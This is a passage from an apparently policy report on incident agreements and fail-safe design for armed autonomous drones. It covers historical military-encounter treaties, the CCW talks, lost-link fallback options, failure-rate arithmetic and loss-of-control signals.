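A new protocol can't copy the 1972 agreement's definitions. The agreement defines an aircraft as a *manned* military craft, and a warship as a vessel with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. Its main terms therefore don't cover armed drones or uncrewed boats. In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft harassed and struck an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash. On a literal reading, the agreement's rules on approaching aircraft did not protect the Reaper. Shugart doubts that confidence-building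 measures would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to violate an agreement can do so.

Many of the duties also fall on people. Commanding officers must follow the letter and the spirit of the collision rules, and aircraft commanders must use prudence. Engineers can program an uncrewed boat to give way to a vessel on its right, but to apply the agreement to such a boat, the parties would have to say who is responsible for it, perhaps the officer who launched it or the one supervising it from shore.

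### The 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement

The next agreement extended the approach to land. The chiefs of the American and Soviet armed forces signed it in June 1989, and it took effect at the start of 1990. It deals with four kinds of dangerous activity:

1. Forces entering the other side's territory because of circumstances beyond their control or through unintentional acts by their personnel.
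2. Using lasers in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment.
3. Hampering the other side's activities in an agreed "special caution area" in a way that could cause injury or damage.
4. Interfering with command-and-control networks in a way that could cause injury or damage.

The parties promised to end any resulting incident quickly and without threatening or using force. Annexes set out how the two sides' forces could contact each other and what to do with people and equipment that had crossed a border by mistake. A joint military commission oversaw the agreement.

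The first and fourth items cover much of the mountain case, in which a drone crosses a border without anyone intending it, possibly after interference with the link to its operators. But a crossing caused by a software error is not an unintentional act by personnel, and lawyers could dispute at length whether a bug is a circumstance beyond the owner's control. A new text should name faults and interference explicitly.

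The ban on using force makes sense for a lost pilot or a truck that took the wrong road, but less so for an armed drone that is ten minutes from an artillery position and has nobody on board to get hurt. Any modern version would need an exception that allows the affected state to destroy the vehicle.

There is little evidence on how well this agreement worked. The Soviet Union broke up within two years of its taking effect, and the rivalry it was meant to manage had faded even sooner.

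### The 2014 understandings with China and the Pacific code

In April 2014 the navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting that includes the American and Chinese navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code is not legally binding. It sets out safe distances, signals and standard radio phrases, and it advises commanders to avoid acts that others could mistake for an attack, such as pointing weapons or fire-control radars at a ship. According to Shugart, it mentions uncrewed aircraft, but navies would still have to update it for fully autonomous ones.

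Later that year the US and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on voluntary notice of major military activities and one on rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and, from 2015, between aircraft. These too are political commitments. The encounter rules draw on the Pacific code and the ordinary collision regulations, so crews on both sides had little new to learn.

These rules contain nothing like the 1971 duty to report one's own weapon. They are written for two crews that have met and want to avoid a misunderstanding, and they rely mostly on the crews talking by radio. An air-defence officer who radios the drone in the mountains will get no answer unless its owner has arranged for someone on the ground to reply.

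### How well states have kept to these rules

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record. Shugart, relying on a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, reports that collisions and near-collisions between the two navies became fewer and less severe, though they did not stop. It is harder to tell how much the agreement contributed, because relations between Washington and Moscow were improving when they signed it, and friendlier governments might have restrained their captains anyway.

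Shugart counts the Soviet "shouldering" of American warships in the 1980s, in which Soviet ships pushed against them, as a case of a party violating an agreement once it became inconvenient. In the best-known example, in February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped an American cruiser and a destroyer in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. This was less clearly a violation, because the agreement covers the high seas and the two governments disagreed about what the American ships were entitled to do closer to shore. The border drone raises the same difficulty, because rules that apply only in undisputed places do not cover the places where rivals are most likely to clash.

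The agreements with China have done worse. Shugart cites several times when Chinese warships risked collisions with American ships despite the memorandum, including one in the South China Sea in 2018 and another in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. In October 2023 the US Department of Defense said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and the number of American flights may also have changed, but the record still suggests that the agreements have not solved the problem.

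India and China are the closest parallel to the mountain case. Their border agreements limit military activity near the disputed line, and one from 1996 bars combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of it without prior notice. Deadly clashes still broke out in 2020, but both CNAS papers argue that the agreements probably saved lives, because the troops mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Shugart writes that cooperation has continued to break down since then, and that violations of one rule have weakened respect for the rest.

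In that clash, soldiers who were angry enough to kill each other by hand still observed a rule against shooting. An autonomous weapon would need the same rule in its software, and the rule would give no protection if that software failed. The older agreements are therefore better evidence of how the people around the weapon will behave than of how the weapon itself will.

### Three proposals for autonomous weapons

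In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. It could be binding or not, but they thought states should write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. States would agree on how their autonomous vehicles should behave near one another and share information about deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states might keep autonomous weapons out of some areas, though they admitted governments would resist any limit that seemed to weaken a territorial claim.

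Their second historical model, after the 1972 agreement, was maritime prize law, which developed in Europe from the 12th century. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of their governments' reach, like a drone that has lost its communications link. Prize law set out which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves, when they could seize cargo and how they had to treat crews.

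Horowitz and Scharre also draw their main warning from prize law. Submarines in the First World War could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are self-enforcing, meaning that a state harms itself by breaking them. For instance, an army that kills prisoners gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death instead of surrendering.

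Some duties in a crisis protocol come close to this standard. If a state falsely reports a malfunction to cover an attack, other states will not believe its next report, even if that one is true. But this deters only a government that expects to need to be believed later. States would probably abandon a rule requiring armed drones to broadcast their position, as they did the submarine rules, because in wartime the broadcasts would help the enemy shoot the drones down.

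Horowitz and Scharre favour rules about outward behaviour because a rival can watch a drone but can't read its code. Shugart makes the same distinction in more detail. Outsiders can check a vehicle's movements, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed, but they can't readily check whether it is acting autonomously or what it would do if attacked.

If no agreement is possible, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could declare how its own systems will act, for example by warning that an autonomous ship or aircraft will fire back if fired upon. If every state adopted a policy of firing only second, they argue, the result could be stable. This works for weapons that function properly. But if a weapon is faulty, the affected state may have good reason to shoot first, and a fleet of other drones that treated the shot as an attack could start the battle the declaration was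 supposed to prevent. A declaration would have to make an exception for destroying a weapon that has strayed.

Kahn's 2023 proposal focuses more on what follows an accident. The framework would guide the states involved, give them ways out of a conflict that neither wants, and provide a basic system of responsibility. It is therefore closer to a crisis protocol than are rules for routine encounters. Kahn argued that governments should act while the technology was mature enough to discuss but could still be shaped. Horowitz and Scharre had warned that acting early is risky. A century ago, governments correctly foresaw that aircraft and poison gas would be dangerous, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that emerged. A protocol that lists events rather than weapons is less exposed to this risk.

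Shugart's 2024 plan is the most specific about procedure. It has three steps, each building on the one before:

1. The United States declares its own rules for uncrewed systems, in coordination with allies and partners that already follow the Pacific code. The suggested partners are Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
2. Washington and Beijing agree on a minimal set of measures through their existing maritime talks.
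3. They negotiate a fuller set. It would include radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed vehicles where feasible, a promise not to blind their navigation sensors or disrupt their control links, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on them.

Shugart also recommends an agreed way to show that an operator has lost control of a vehicle. This measure is the most useful for the drone in the mountains, because the air-defence officer would learn of the loss of control before the two governments had spoken.

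At every step, each side could suspend the measures, except for the nuclear ban. Shugart acknowledges that both might do so in a serious crisis. Governments may value drones because they can threaten or destroy one without killing anybody, as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, and may not want rules that remove this option. The plan would therefore help mainly in ordinary times, by preventing some of the incidents that lead to a crisis. A failure protocol also has to work during a crisis. It would be better to let states suspend the rules for routine encounters but keep the duty to report a lost weapon, because a state gains little from letting its rival mistake an accident for an attack.

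### Surveillance and deliberate provocation

China has long objected that safety rules can encourage the behaviour that makes encounters dangerous. American ships and aircraft gather intelligence close to the Chinese coast. China argues that if both sides agree how to do this safely, the United States will do more of it and China will seem to have accepted it. The 1972 agreement gives this objection some support, since its rule on how far away surveillance ships must stay implies that they will be there.

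A protocol for failures can avoid most of the problem. It only needs rules on what the owner does after losing control of a drone, not on how close the drone may normally fly. The parties can add that nothing in the text affects anyone's claims to territory or rights of passage. China signed the 2014 rules despite its doubts, and in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, according to Horowitz and Scharre. He used the 1972 agreement as an example.

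It will be harder to agree on whether trust or verification should come first. Shugart reports that China tends to see trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. China also worries that inspections favour the stronger side, and prefers multilateral arrangements for them. A first agreement with China should probably leave out inspections and rely on radar and radio evidence.

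A simpler objection, and a correct one, is that rules don't stop deliberate provocation. The pilot who harassed the Reaper and the captains who pushed against American ships knew what they were doing. But a clear rule can make a deliberate act easier to recognise. If the owner has promised to call within two minutes of losing control and no call comes, the air-defence officer has some evidence of an attack, but not proof, because the operators may not have noticed the failure.

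### Ban or manage

States and campaigners who want to prohibit many autonomous weapons raise a different objection. Agreeing on what to do when such weapons go wrong may suggest that fielding them is acceptable. It also takes up diplomats' time, and a government that opposes a ban can point to its safety rules as proof that no ban is needed.

Shugart's 2024 paper gives supporters of a ban further grounds for suspicion. It argues that the large-scale deployment of lethal autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable, so governments should concentrate on managing them. It also argues that the United States should move early, because whoever frames a problem first gains a lasting advantage. Supporters of a ban could agree about this advantage and conclude that they must resist the American framing.

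The case that autonomous weapons are inevitable is fairly strong for some types. Shugart mentions Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, and an American anti-ship missile that can pick out its target. Both probably already meet some states' definitions of an autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous software would also be hard to verify from outside. The case is weaker for weapons used against people, and Shugart concedes that autonomous land weapons are likely to face more resistance because they would more often target personnel.

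A ban on autonomous weapons and a crisis protocol for them conflict less than either side sometimes suggests. A ban would not remove remotely piloted drones, which can also lose their links or be hacked. Some states would stay outside the ban, and their neighbours would still need a way to reach them in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 on what to do about nuclear accidents without settling whether anyone should have nuclear weapons. The drafters can also state that the protocol doesn't make any weapon lawful. This won't stop a government from using the protocol to justify its weapons, so supporters of a ban can reasonably insist that the two negotiations stay separate.

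### The Geneva talks and their draft

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. That is why the November 2026 review conference gave its experts until 2028 to draft an instrument without settling its legal force. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to start treaty negotiations to Russia. Jurist also names the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

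Most governments wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, which Jurist explains includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that a Peruvian diplomat then offered a slower timetable of 15 days a year for two years. That version would also have produced a draft treaty, but the conference did not accept it in that form.

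The experts could already build on the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025 that contains three provisions relevant to failed weapons.

Under the first, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could meet this standard with only a radio-operated off-switch, which would not help the operators in the mountains, who have lost their radio link.

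The second concerns "unintended engagements", which would include an attack on the wrong target. States should provide clear controls, instructions and training to make these less likely. These steps might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but they are taken before an incident and don't cover what to do once one has begun.

Under the third, states *must* have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. Because the reporting is internal, states do not have to notify a country hit by their weapons. A drone that crosses a border and circles without firing may not count as an incident, and the laws of war may not apply before fighting starts.

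The December draft from the GGE on LAWS did not mention malfunction by name, nor did it mention hacking or any duty to notify another state. It would have banned the use of weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. That ban might rule out a badly unreliable weapon, but it would not help when a usually reliable one fails.

The group revised the December wording up to the last days of its talks. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair later reported that the experts had adopted their set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, reported that passages on human control and protection had been cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted text incomplete but good enough to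 begin negotiating a treaty. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had backed the prohibitions in the July version and warned against weakening its definition.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, shows how the unsettled legal form affected the content. One paragraph would have told states not to make or acquire weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, and so removed the whole paragraph. Austria and Brazil said they regretted its removal. France reminded the group that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye later stated that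 the elements created no new legal obligations.

The same argument could stall a clause on failed weapons between now and 2028. The clause could be a single sentence on the 1971 model, requiring a state that loses control of an armed autonomous weapon to immediately warn any state the weapon may reach. In Geneva, any one of the 128 parties could block it. The two governments in the mountain dispute could adopt it without waiting for the outcome there.

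## Setting what the weapon does when control is lost

A signed agreement doesn't help the air-defence officer if the drone keeps coming. The drone's behaviour in the first few minutes after control is lost depends mostly on settings that the owner's engineers and commanders chose before take-off. A protocol can recommend some settings and discourage others, but every setting carries some danger and can fail.

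### Six fallbacks and their dangers

A fallback needs a trigger, such as 30 seconds without a signal from the operators, and an action. There are six main actions.

| Action | What it depends on | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | A correct position and enough fuel | False navigation signals can lead the weapon to the wrong place. |
| Loiter (circle and wait) | Fuel and a safe place to circle | The weapon stays armed and in the air, and eventually runs out of fuel. |
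| Land or stop | Somewhere harmless to come down | The other side may capture it, or people nearby may get hurt. |
| Disarm | A mechanism that makes the gun or warhead unusable | Outsiders can't see that it has worked, and a heavy aircraft can still crash into something. |
| Self-destruct | A charge that fires only when it should | Debris can kill people, and the explosion may look like an attack. |
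| Continue the mission | The weapon's own sensors and software | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack. |

Not every weapon has all six options. A missile ten seconds from its target can't circle or return to base, and many loitering munitions can't land. Stopping a gun that protects a ship from missiles isn't safe, because the crew may die if the next missile is real. A sea drone that stops its engine drifts with its explosives still on board.

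For a patrol drone near a disputed border, the best choice is probably to disarm and fly home. Disarming limits the harm, and the officer can see the turn on radar. The owner still has to plan the return, because the straight route may cross the neighbour's territory where the border bends. The owner's air defences may also fire at an aircraft that returns unannounced and doesn't identify itself, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

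One argument for having a drone circle before it goes home is that many breaks in a radio link last only seconds, and a drone that went home after each one would seldom finish a patrol. The owner could let the drone circle for a minute on the owner's side of the line, but not beyond it.

### Limits on area, time and targets

Limits that the owner sets before launch can contain a weapon even if its fallback fails. The most obvious is a limit on area, such as a boundary that the drone may not cross or fire beyond. But this works only if the drone measures its position correctly. False signals that shift its apparent position by ten kilometres move the boundary by the same distance. Designers can reduce this risk by having the drone check its satellite position against its motion sensors or stored images of the ground.

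A time limit needs only a working clock, and a fuel limit works even without one. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone with one hour of fuel can't travel more than 180 kilometres in still air, no matter who controls it. With less fuel, the Tu-141 could not have reached Zagreb. Limiting fuel is crude and shortens every patrol, but a hacker can't undo it by radio.

Time limits also matter when fighting stops, because a drone that has lost its link can't receive news of a ceasefire. Its time limit should expire before its orders become badly outdated.

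Limits on targets are weaker protection against failure. An owner might let a drone attack radars but not people or ordinary vehicles. This rules out many bad attacks if the drone's recognition software works, but that software may be what has failed.

### Cut-offs outside the main computer

If the program that flies a drone also enforces its limits, one bug can make both fail. For a similar reason, rocket engineers have long given launch vehicles a separate flight termination system, with its own batteries and receivers, so that a safety officer can destroy a rocket whose guidance has failed. An armed drone could carry a small independent clock and position sensor that can shut off its fuel or block its arming circuit. The flight computer could not change their settings.

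Such a device adds weight, can go off by mistake, and doesn't make the drone fail-safe. UNIDIR points out that disasters have happened in systems that had several technical back-ups.

A cut-off triggered by radio gives hackers another command to steal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. Washington would therefore be very unlikely to give a rival a code for stopping American drones, even in exchange for a code to stop the rival's. If the weapon's own clock and position trigger the cut-off, nobody outside needs a code.

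### What the mine treaties require

Since 1907, states have written rules for what unsupervised weapons must do when control is lost. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss their target.

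The one-hour limit would be far too long for an aircraft. A mine drifting at two knots moves less than four kilometres in an hour, while the drone over the mountains covers that distance in about 75 seconds. Drafters who borrow the idea should first decide how far a weapon may travel out of control, then calculate the time limit from that distance.

According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, it has never strictly applied in any war. One reason is that it binds a state only if every country fighting has joined. According to the article, it still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. A new protocol would age better if it specified the required result, such as "harmless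 within two minutes", and left the mechanism open.

Amended Protocol II, which the CCW's members adopted in 1996, comes closer to an engineering standard. Its figures apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to other anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
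- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, for example a battery that runs down.
- After 120 days, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine.

If the self-destruct mechanism fails in the full 10% of mines, the back-up may fail in only 1% of those to stay within the limit of one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). A battery makes a good back-up because it runs down without a signal, a computer or a working detonator. The limit applies to both mechanisms together, so a designer has to allow for faults that disable both.

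The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all joined this protocol, so governments that distrust one another have already accepted numerical failure rates for a weapon that nobody supervises. But these rates don't cover anti-vehicle mines, which, when scattered, need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". This looser rule may be a better guide to what armies would accept for an expensive drone.

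Tests can also understate how often weapons fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, clearance crews in Kuwait found far more unexploded American scatterable mines than the failure rate in tests implied, according to a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office.

### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has no comparable figures. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the latest public version was still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

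The directive defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which include coding errors, jamming, false signals and cyberattacks. "Minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive does not specify how many are acceptable.

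A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to break off.

Under this rule, losing the link isn't in itself a reason to stop, so an approved drone that is still within its limits could go on attacking. Breaking off an attack is also an incomplete fallback, because the directive leaves open whether the drone then flies home, circles or lands.

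Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The Pentagon must also design AI capabilities so that it can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. There is no explicit requirement that deactivation work when the communications link is down.

The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule on lost communications, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and lost communications, it was not allowed to select new targets by itself. The 2023 version does not include this rule.

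The change probably matters less than it seems. A weapon that begins to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with one need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by firing at equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, an option that Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. A border crisis would be an obvious occasion for a waiver.

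Michael Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Pentagon officials also repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A rival therefore can't use the directive to predict what a particular American drone will do when it loses contact.

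The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, extends some of these ideas to other countries. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They should also be able to respond if a deployed system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it sets no time limit or failure rate. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

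### Two owners that shot down their own aircraft

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper lost control of the drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Reapers normally have a preset route to follow when their control link fails, but this one stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghanistan towards Tajikistan. An American F-15E fighter fired a missile that destroyed the drone's engine. The crew then regained contact and steered the falling drone into a mountain.

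On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large experimental Russian attack drone, over eastern Ukraine. The fighter had been flying near the drone, which had apparently stopped responding to its operators and was over Ukrainian-held territory. The drone crashed near Kostiantynivka, where Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage and the remains of a glide bomb. Russia has not publicly explained the shootdown, so the loss of control is a plausible inference.

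As far as outsiders know, neither drone was strictly an autonomous weapon, but both cases show how an owner can stop an aircraft when its other controls have failed. This worked because a crewed fighter was close enough to act. In the mountain case, a fighter waiting on a runway would probably not catch the drone within ten minutes. Russia's decision also left a secret aircraft in enemy hands, although it might have lost more if the S-70 had come down intact.

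### How often a fallback might fail

In a hypothetical example, a state sends 200 drones on a mission, 5% lose their link, and the fallback fails in 1% of those. On average, ten drones lose their link per mission, and one becomes uncontrolled every ten missions.

If each drone fails independently of the others, its chance of becoming uncontrolled is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

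1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5% per mission. After seven such missions, the chance of at least one uncontrolled drone is about even.

Now suppose an enemy jams every link. All 200 drones then depend on their fallback, so the expected number of uncontrolled drones rises twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2, even though the enemy has done nothing to the fallback itself. The chance of at least one uncontrolled drone rises to about 87%.

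A stricter standard of one failure per thousand fallbacks, as in the combined limit for mines, would lower the expected number of failures in the jammed mission to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to about 18%. But showing that a drone meets such a standard is expensive. To be 95% confident that no more than one fallback in a hundred fails, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. For one in a thousand, they need about 3,000, and they may have to start again after a major software update.

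### When one fault affects every drone

The calculation assumes that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which isn't true of common-mode failures. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every fallback fail together. Engineers often use an intermediate assumption, in which a fixed share of failures, called the beta factor, affects all units at once. The table compares these three cases for the mission in which the enemy jams all 200 links.

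| Assumption | Expected uncontrolled drones | Chance of at least one | Chance of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure is independent | 2 | 87% | Practically zero |
| One-tenth of the failure risk is shared | 2 | 84% | 0.1% |
| All of the failure risk is shared | 2 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of stray drones is the same in each row, but the rows are very different for the neighbour. Sharing all of the risk makes an incident less likely but far worse. A phone call might settle an incident involving two stray drones, but 200 crossing the line together would look like the start of a war.

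The second assumption, that the fallback works as well under jamming as in an ordinary loss of contact, is also doubtful. A jammer that cuts the control link may also block the satellite signals the drone needs to find its way home. Testers who only switched off a radio on a range without jamming would not discover this. If the failure rate under jamming were 10% instead of 1%, the expected number of uncontrolled drones would be 20.

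An owner can reduce shared failures by buying the cut-off from a different supplier, with different software and sensors. Fast updates let engineers repair a whole fleet overnight, but a faulty update can break the fleet just as quickly, so the owner can also install each update on a few drones before the rest. Directive 3000.09 calls for testing after changes to a weapon to check that critical safety features still work. It also requires the Pentagon to show, before fielding, that it can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

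Shared flaws are hard to find in advance. UNIDIR's paper draws on the idea that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, where tight coupling means that a change in one part immediately affects another. Many components in such systems share connections, so people may not know which one has failed. An owner that reports a low failure rate to its neighbour should therefore explain how much of that figure depends on assuming that failures are independent. After one unexplained failure, it should also consider standing down the other drones of that type.

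### The incentive to jam

An enemy can exploit a harmless fallback. If 200 drones fly home whenever they lose their links, an enemy can defeat the mission by jamming alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them crash or drift off course when the link breaks. CSIS concludes that drones need enough autonomy to plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it without that link.

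A drone that keeps fighting after losing contact with its operators gives the enemy less reason to jam it. But contact may have been lost because something has gone wrong, and the operators can no longer stop an attack on the wrong target. This setting also makes jamming more dangerous for the state that does it. An air-defence officer might jam an approaching drone as a milder alternative to shooting it down, and so block the owner's order to turn back.

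Some defaults fall between these two. The rule from 2012 would let a drone attack a target that a person had already selected, but not choose a new one. In the mountain case, it would protect the artillery, because nobody had selected it. Jamming would still have some effect, since the drone could not respond to new targets. The situation may have changed since the person chose the target, so the permission should expire after a few minutes.

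The owner could also use different settings for peacetime and war. Little is lost if a patrol goes home early in peacetime, so the protocol could require a harmless fallback for all armed drones near the line until fighting begins. Armies would accept this much more readily than a wartime rule. But commanders who expect an attack will want to change the setting early, perhaps when a mistake would be most dangerous, and the other side couldn't see the change. The protocol could slow the change by requiring a senior commander's approval, and it could require the owner to announce it, but an owner that expected to fight might not comply.

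Horowitz and Scharre warn in the CNAS paper that pre-set actions limit leaders' choices, and this applies to harmless fallbacks too. Suppose a government wants to keep a drone patrol over a disputed peak during negotiations. If its neighbour's jammer triggers the drones' return home, the government may appear to have backed down when it did not choose to. This is a real drawback, but the government can send another patrol the next morning, whereas it could not take back a pre-set attack. Leaders who must commit to an action in advance should prefer one they can reverse.

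The same paper gives a practical reason to keep fallbacks simple: autonomous systems can be so complex that their users don't fully understand what the systems may do in a given situation. A drone with one fallback on each side of the line is easier to predict than one that weighs fuel, weather and the importance of its mission. Predictability matters to the owner's duty officer, who may have to tell a foreign counterpart what the drone is about to do.

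The fallback is useful to the neighbour only if the owner reveals some of it, but that also shows the neighbour what jamming will achieve. The owner can limit what the neighbour learns by disclosing only the visible result, such as "After losing contact, the drone will turn away from the line within two minutes." The officer can check this on radar without learning which frequencies the drone uses or how it detects the loss of contact.

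### Whether a hacked weapon will obey its fallback

All these settings work only if the weapon still follows them. Simple jamming leaves the software intact, so the fallback should start as designed unless it needs the jammed signals.

An enemy can use false navigation signals to misdirect a weapon that returns home when it loses its control link. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer later claimed that specialists had jammed its control link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no outsider has established which account is true. The method is plausible enough that designers shouldn't let "return home" depend on satellite signals alone.

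A full takeover is worse because an intruder who can change the software can delete the fallback, or make the link appear to be working so that the fallback never starts. A saboteur inside the owner's forces can do the same before launch. An intruder may also trigger the fallback deliberately, for example to make the weapon self-destruct over a town.

Some attackers may care more about causing an incident than about capturing the weapon. In a letter about the Pentagon's new directive, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the host country might then restrict American access to its bases. A third party could try something similar on the mountain border if it wanted the two neighbours to fight.

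If an intruder takes control of the weapon, the owner can rely only on limits that the intruder can't change through the software, such as the fuel in the tank, a separate clock, or a battery that the warhead needs to detonate. An insider with physical access may defeat even these. The two-minute turn is therefore useful partly as a test. If the drone has not turned by then, the operators should assume that its fallback has failed or that someone has disabled it, and they should tell the air-defence officer while there is still time to shoot.

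## Warning the other side

When the mountain drone misses its turn, the operators know something is wrong, but the air-defence officer sees only an armed aircraft on an attack route. The quickest warning would be a light or radio code from the drone. A message from the owner takes longer but can explain more, and it is the only warning left if the drone's signal has also failed.

### Signals from the weapon itself

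Ships have long had signals for lost control. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" when some exceptional circumstance leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, and so unable to keep out of the way of others. At night it shows two red lights, one above the other, and by day two black balls. In fog it sounds one long blast and two short ones. It can also report its status over AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course.

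These signals tell other ships to keep clear, which suits a freighter with a broken engine. They are less suited to an explosive boat doing 30 knots towards a harbour, because its engine and rudder work and the danger comes from its warhead. Vessels under 12 metres long don't have to show the lights or shapes, and many sea drones are about half that length. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) adds that the regulations need amendments for uncrewed vessels, covering lights, shapes, sound and distress signals, and the responsibilities of remote operators.

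Aircraft carry transponders, which respond to radar signals with a four-digit code. In American airspace, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link can switch to code 7400. This tells air traffic controllers that the aircraft is following stored instructions and that its pilot can't change them. The code would help an air-defence officer only if the officer also knew what those instructions were, such as turning away within two minutes. It doesn't confirm that the aircraft is carrying them out correctly, so a protocol would need another code for a drone that has failed to turn. Code 7500 already signals a hijacking, but a hacker who had taken over a drone would be unlikely to send it.

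Shugart recommends a signal, which could be a light or a broadcast, for a vehicle that has "gone rogue." CNAS notes that the other side can check AIS broadcasts from ships, or ADS-B broadcasts from aircraft, against its own radar.

For the mountain drone, a flashing light and a transponder code would probably be enough. The separate clock that can cut off the drone's fuel could also control these signals. While the link works, the operators' equipment would send a short message every few seconds to keep them off. If the messages stopped for two minutes, both would start automatically.

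### Why an owner might refuse, and how others might cheat

Militaries would refuse such a signal in wartime, as they would any duty to broadcast a drone's position. Even in peacetime, a rival that jams the link and sees the loss-of-control light come on two minutes later learns that its jamming works. CNAS notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed vehicle to see how it reacts, and the light would give that state a clear reaction to look for.

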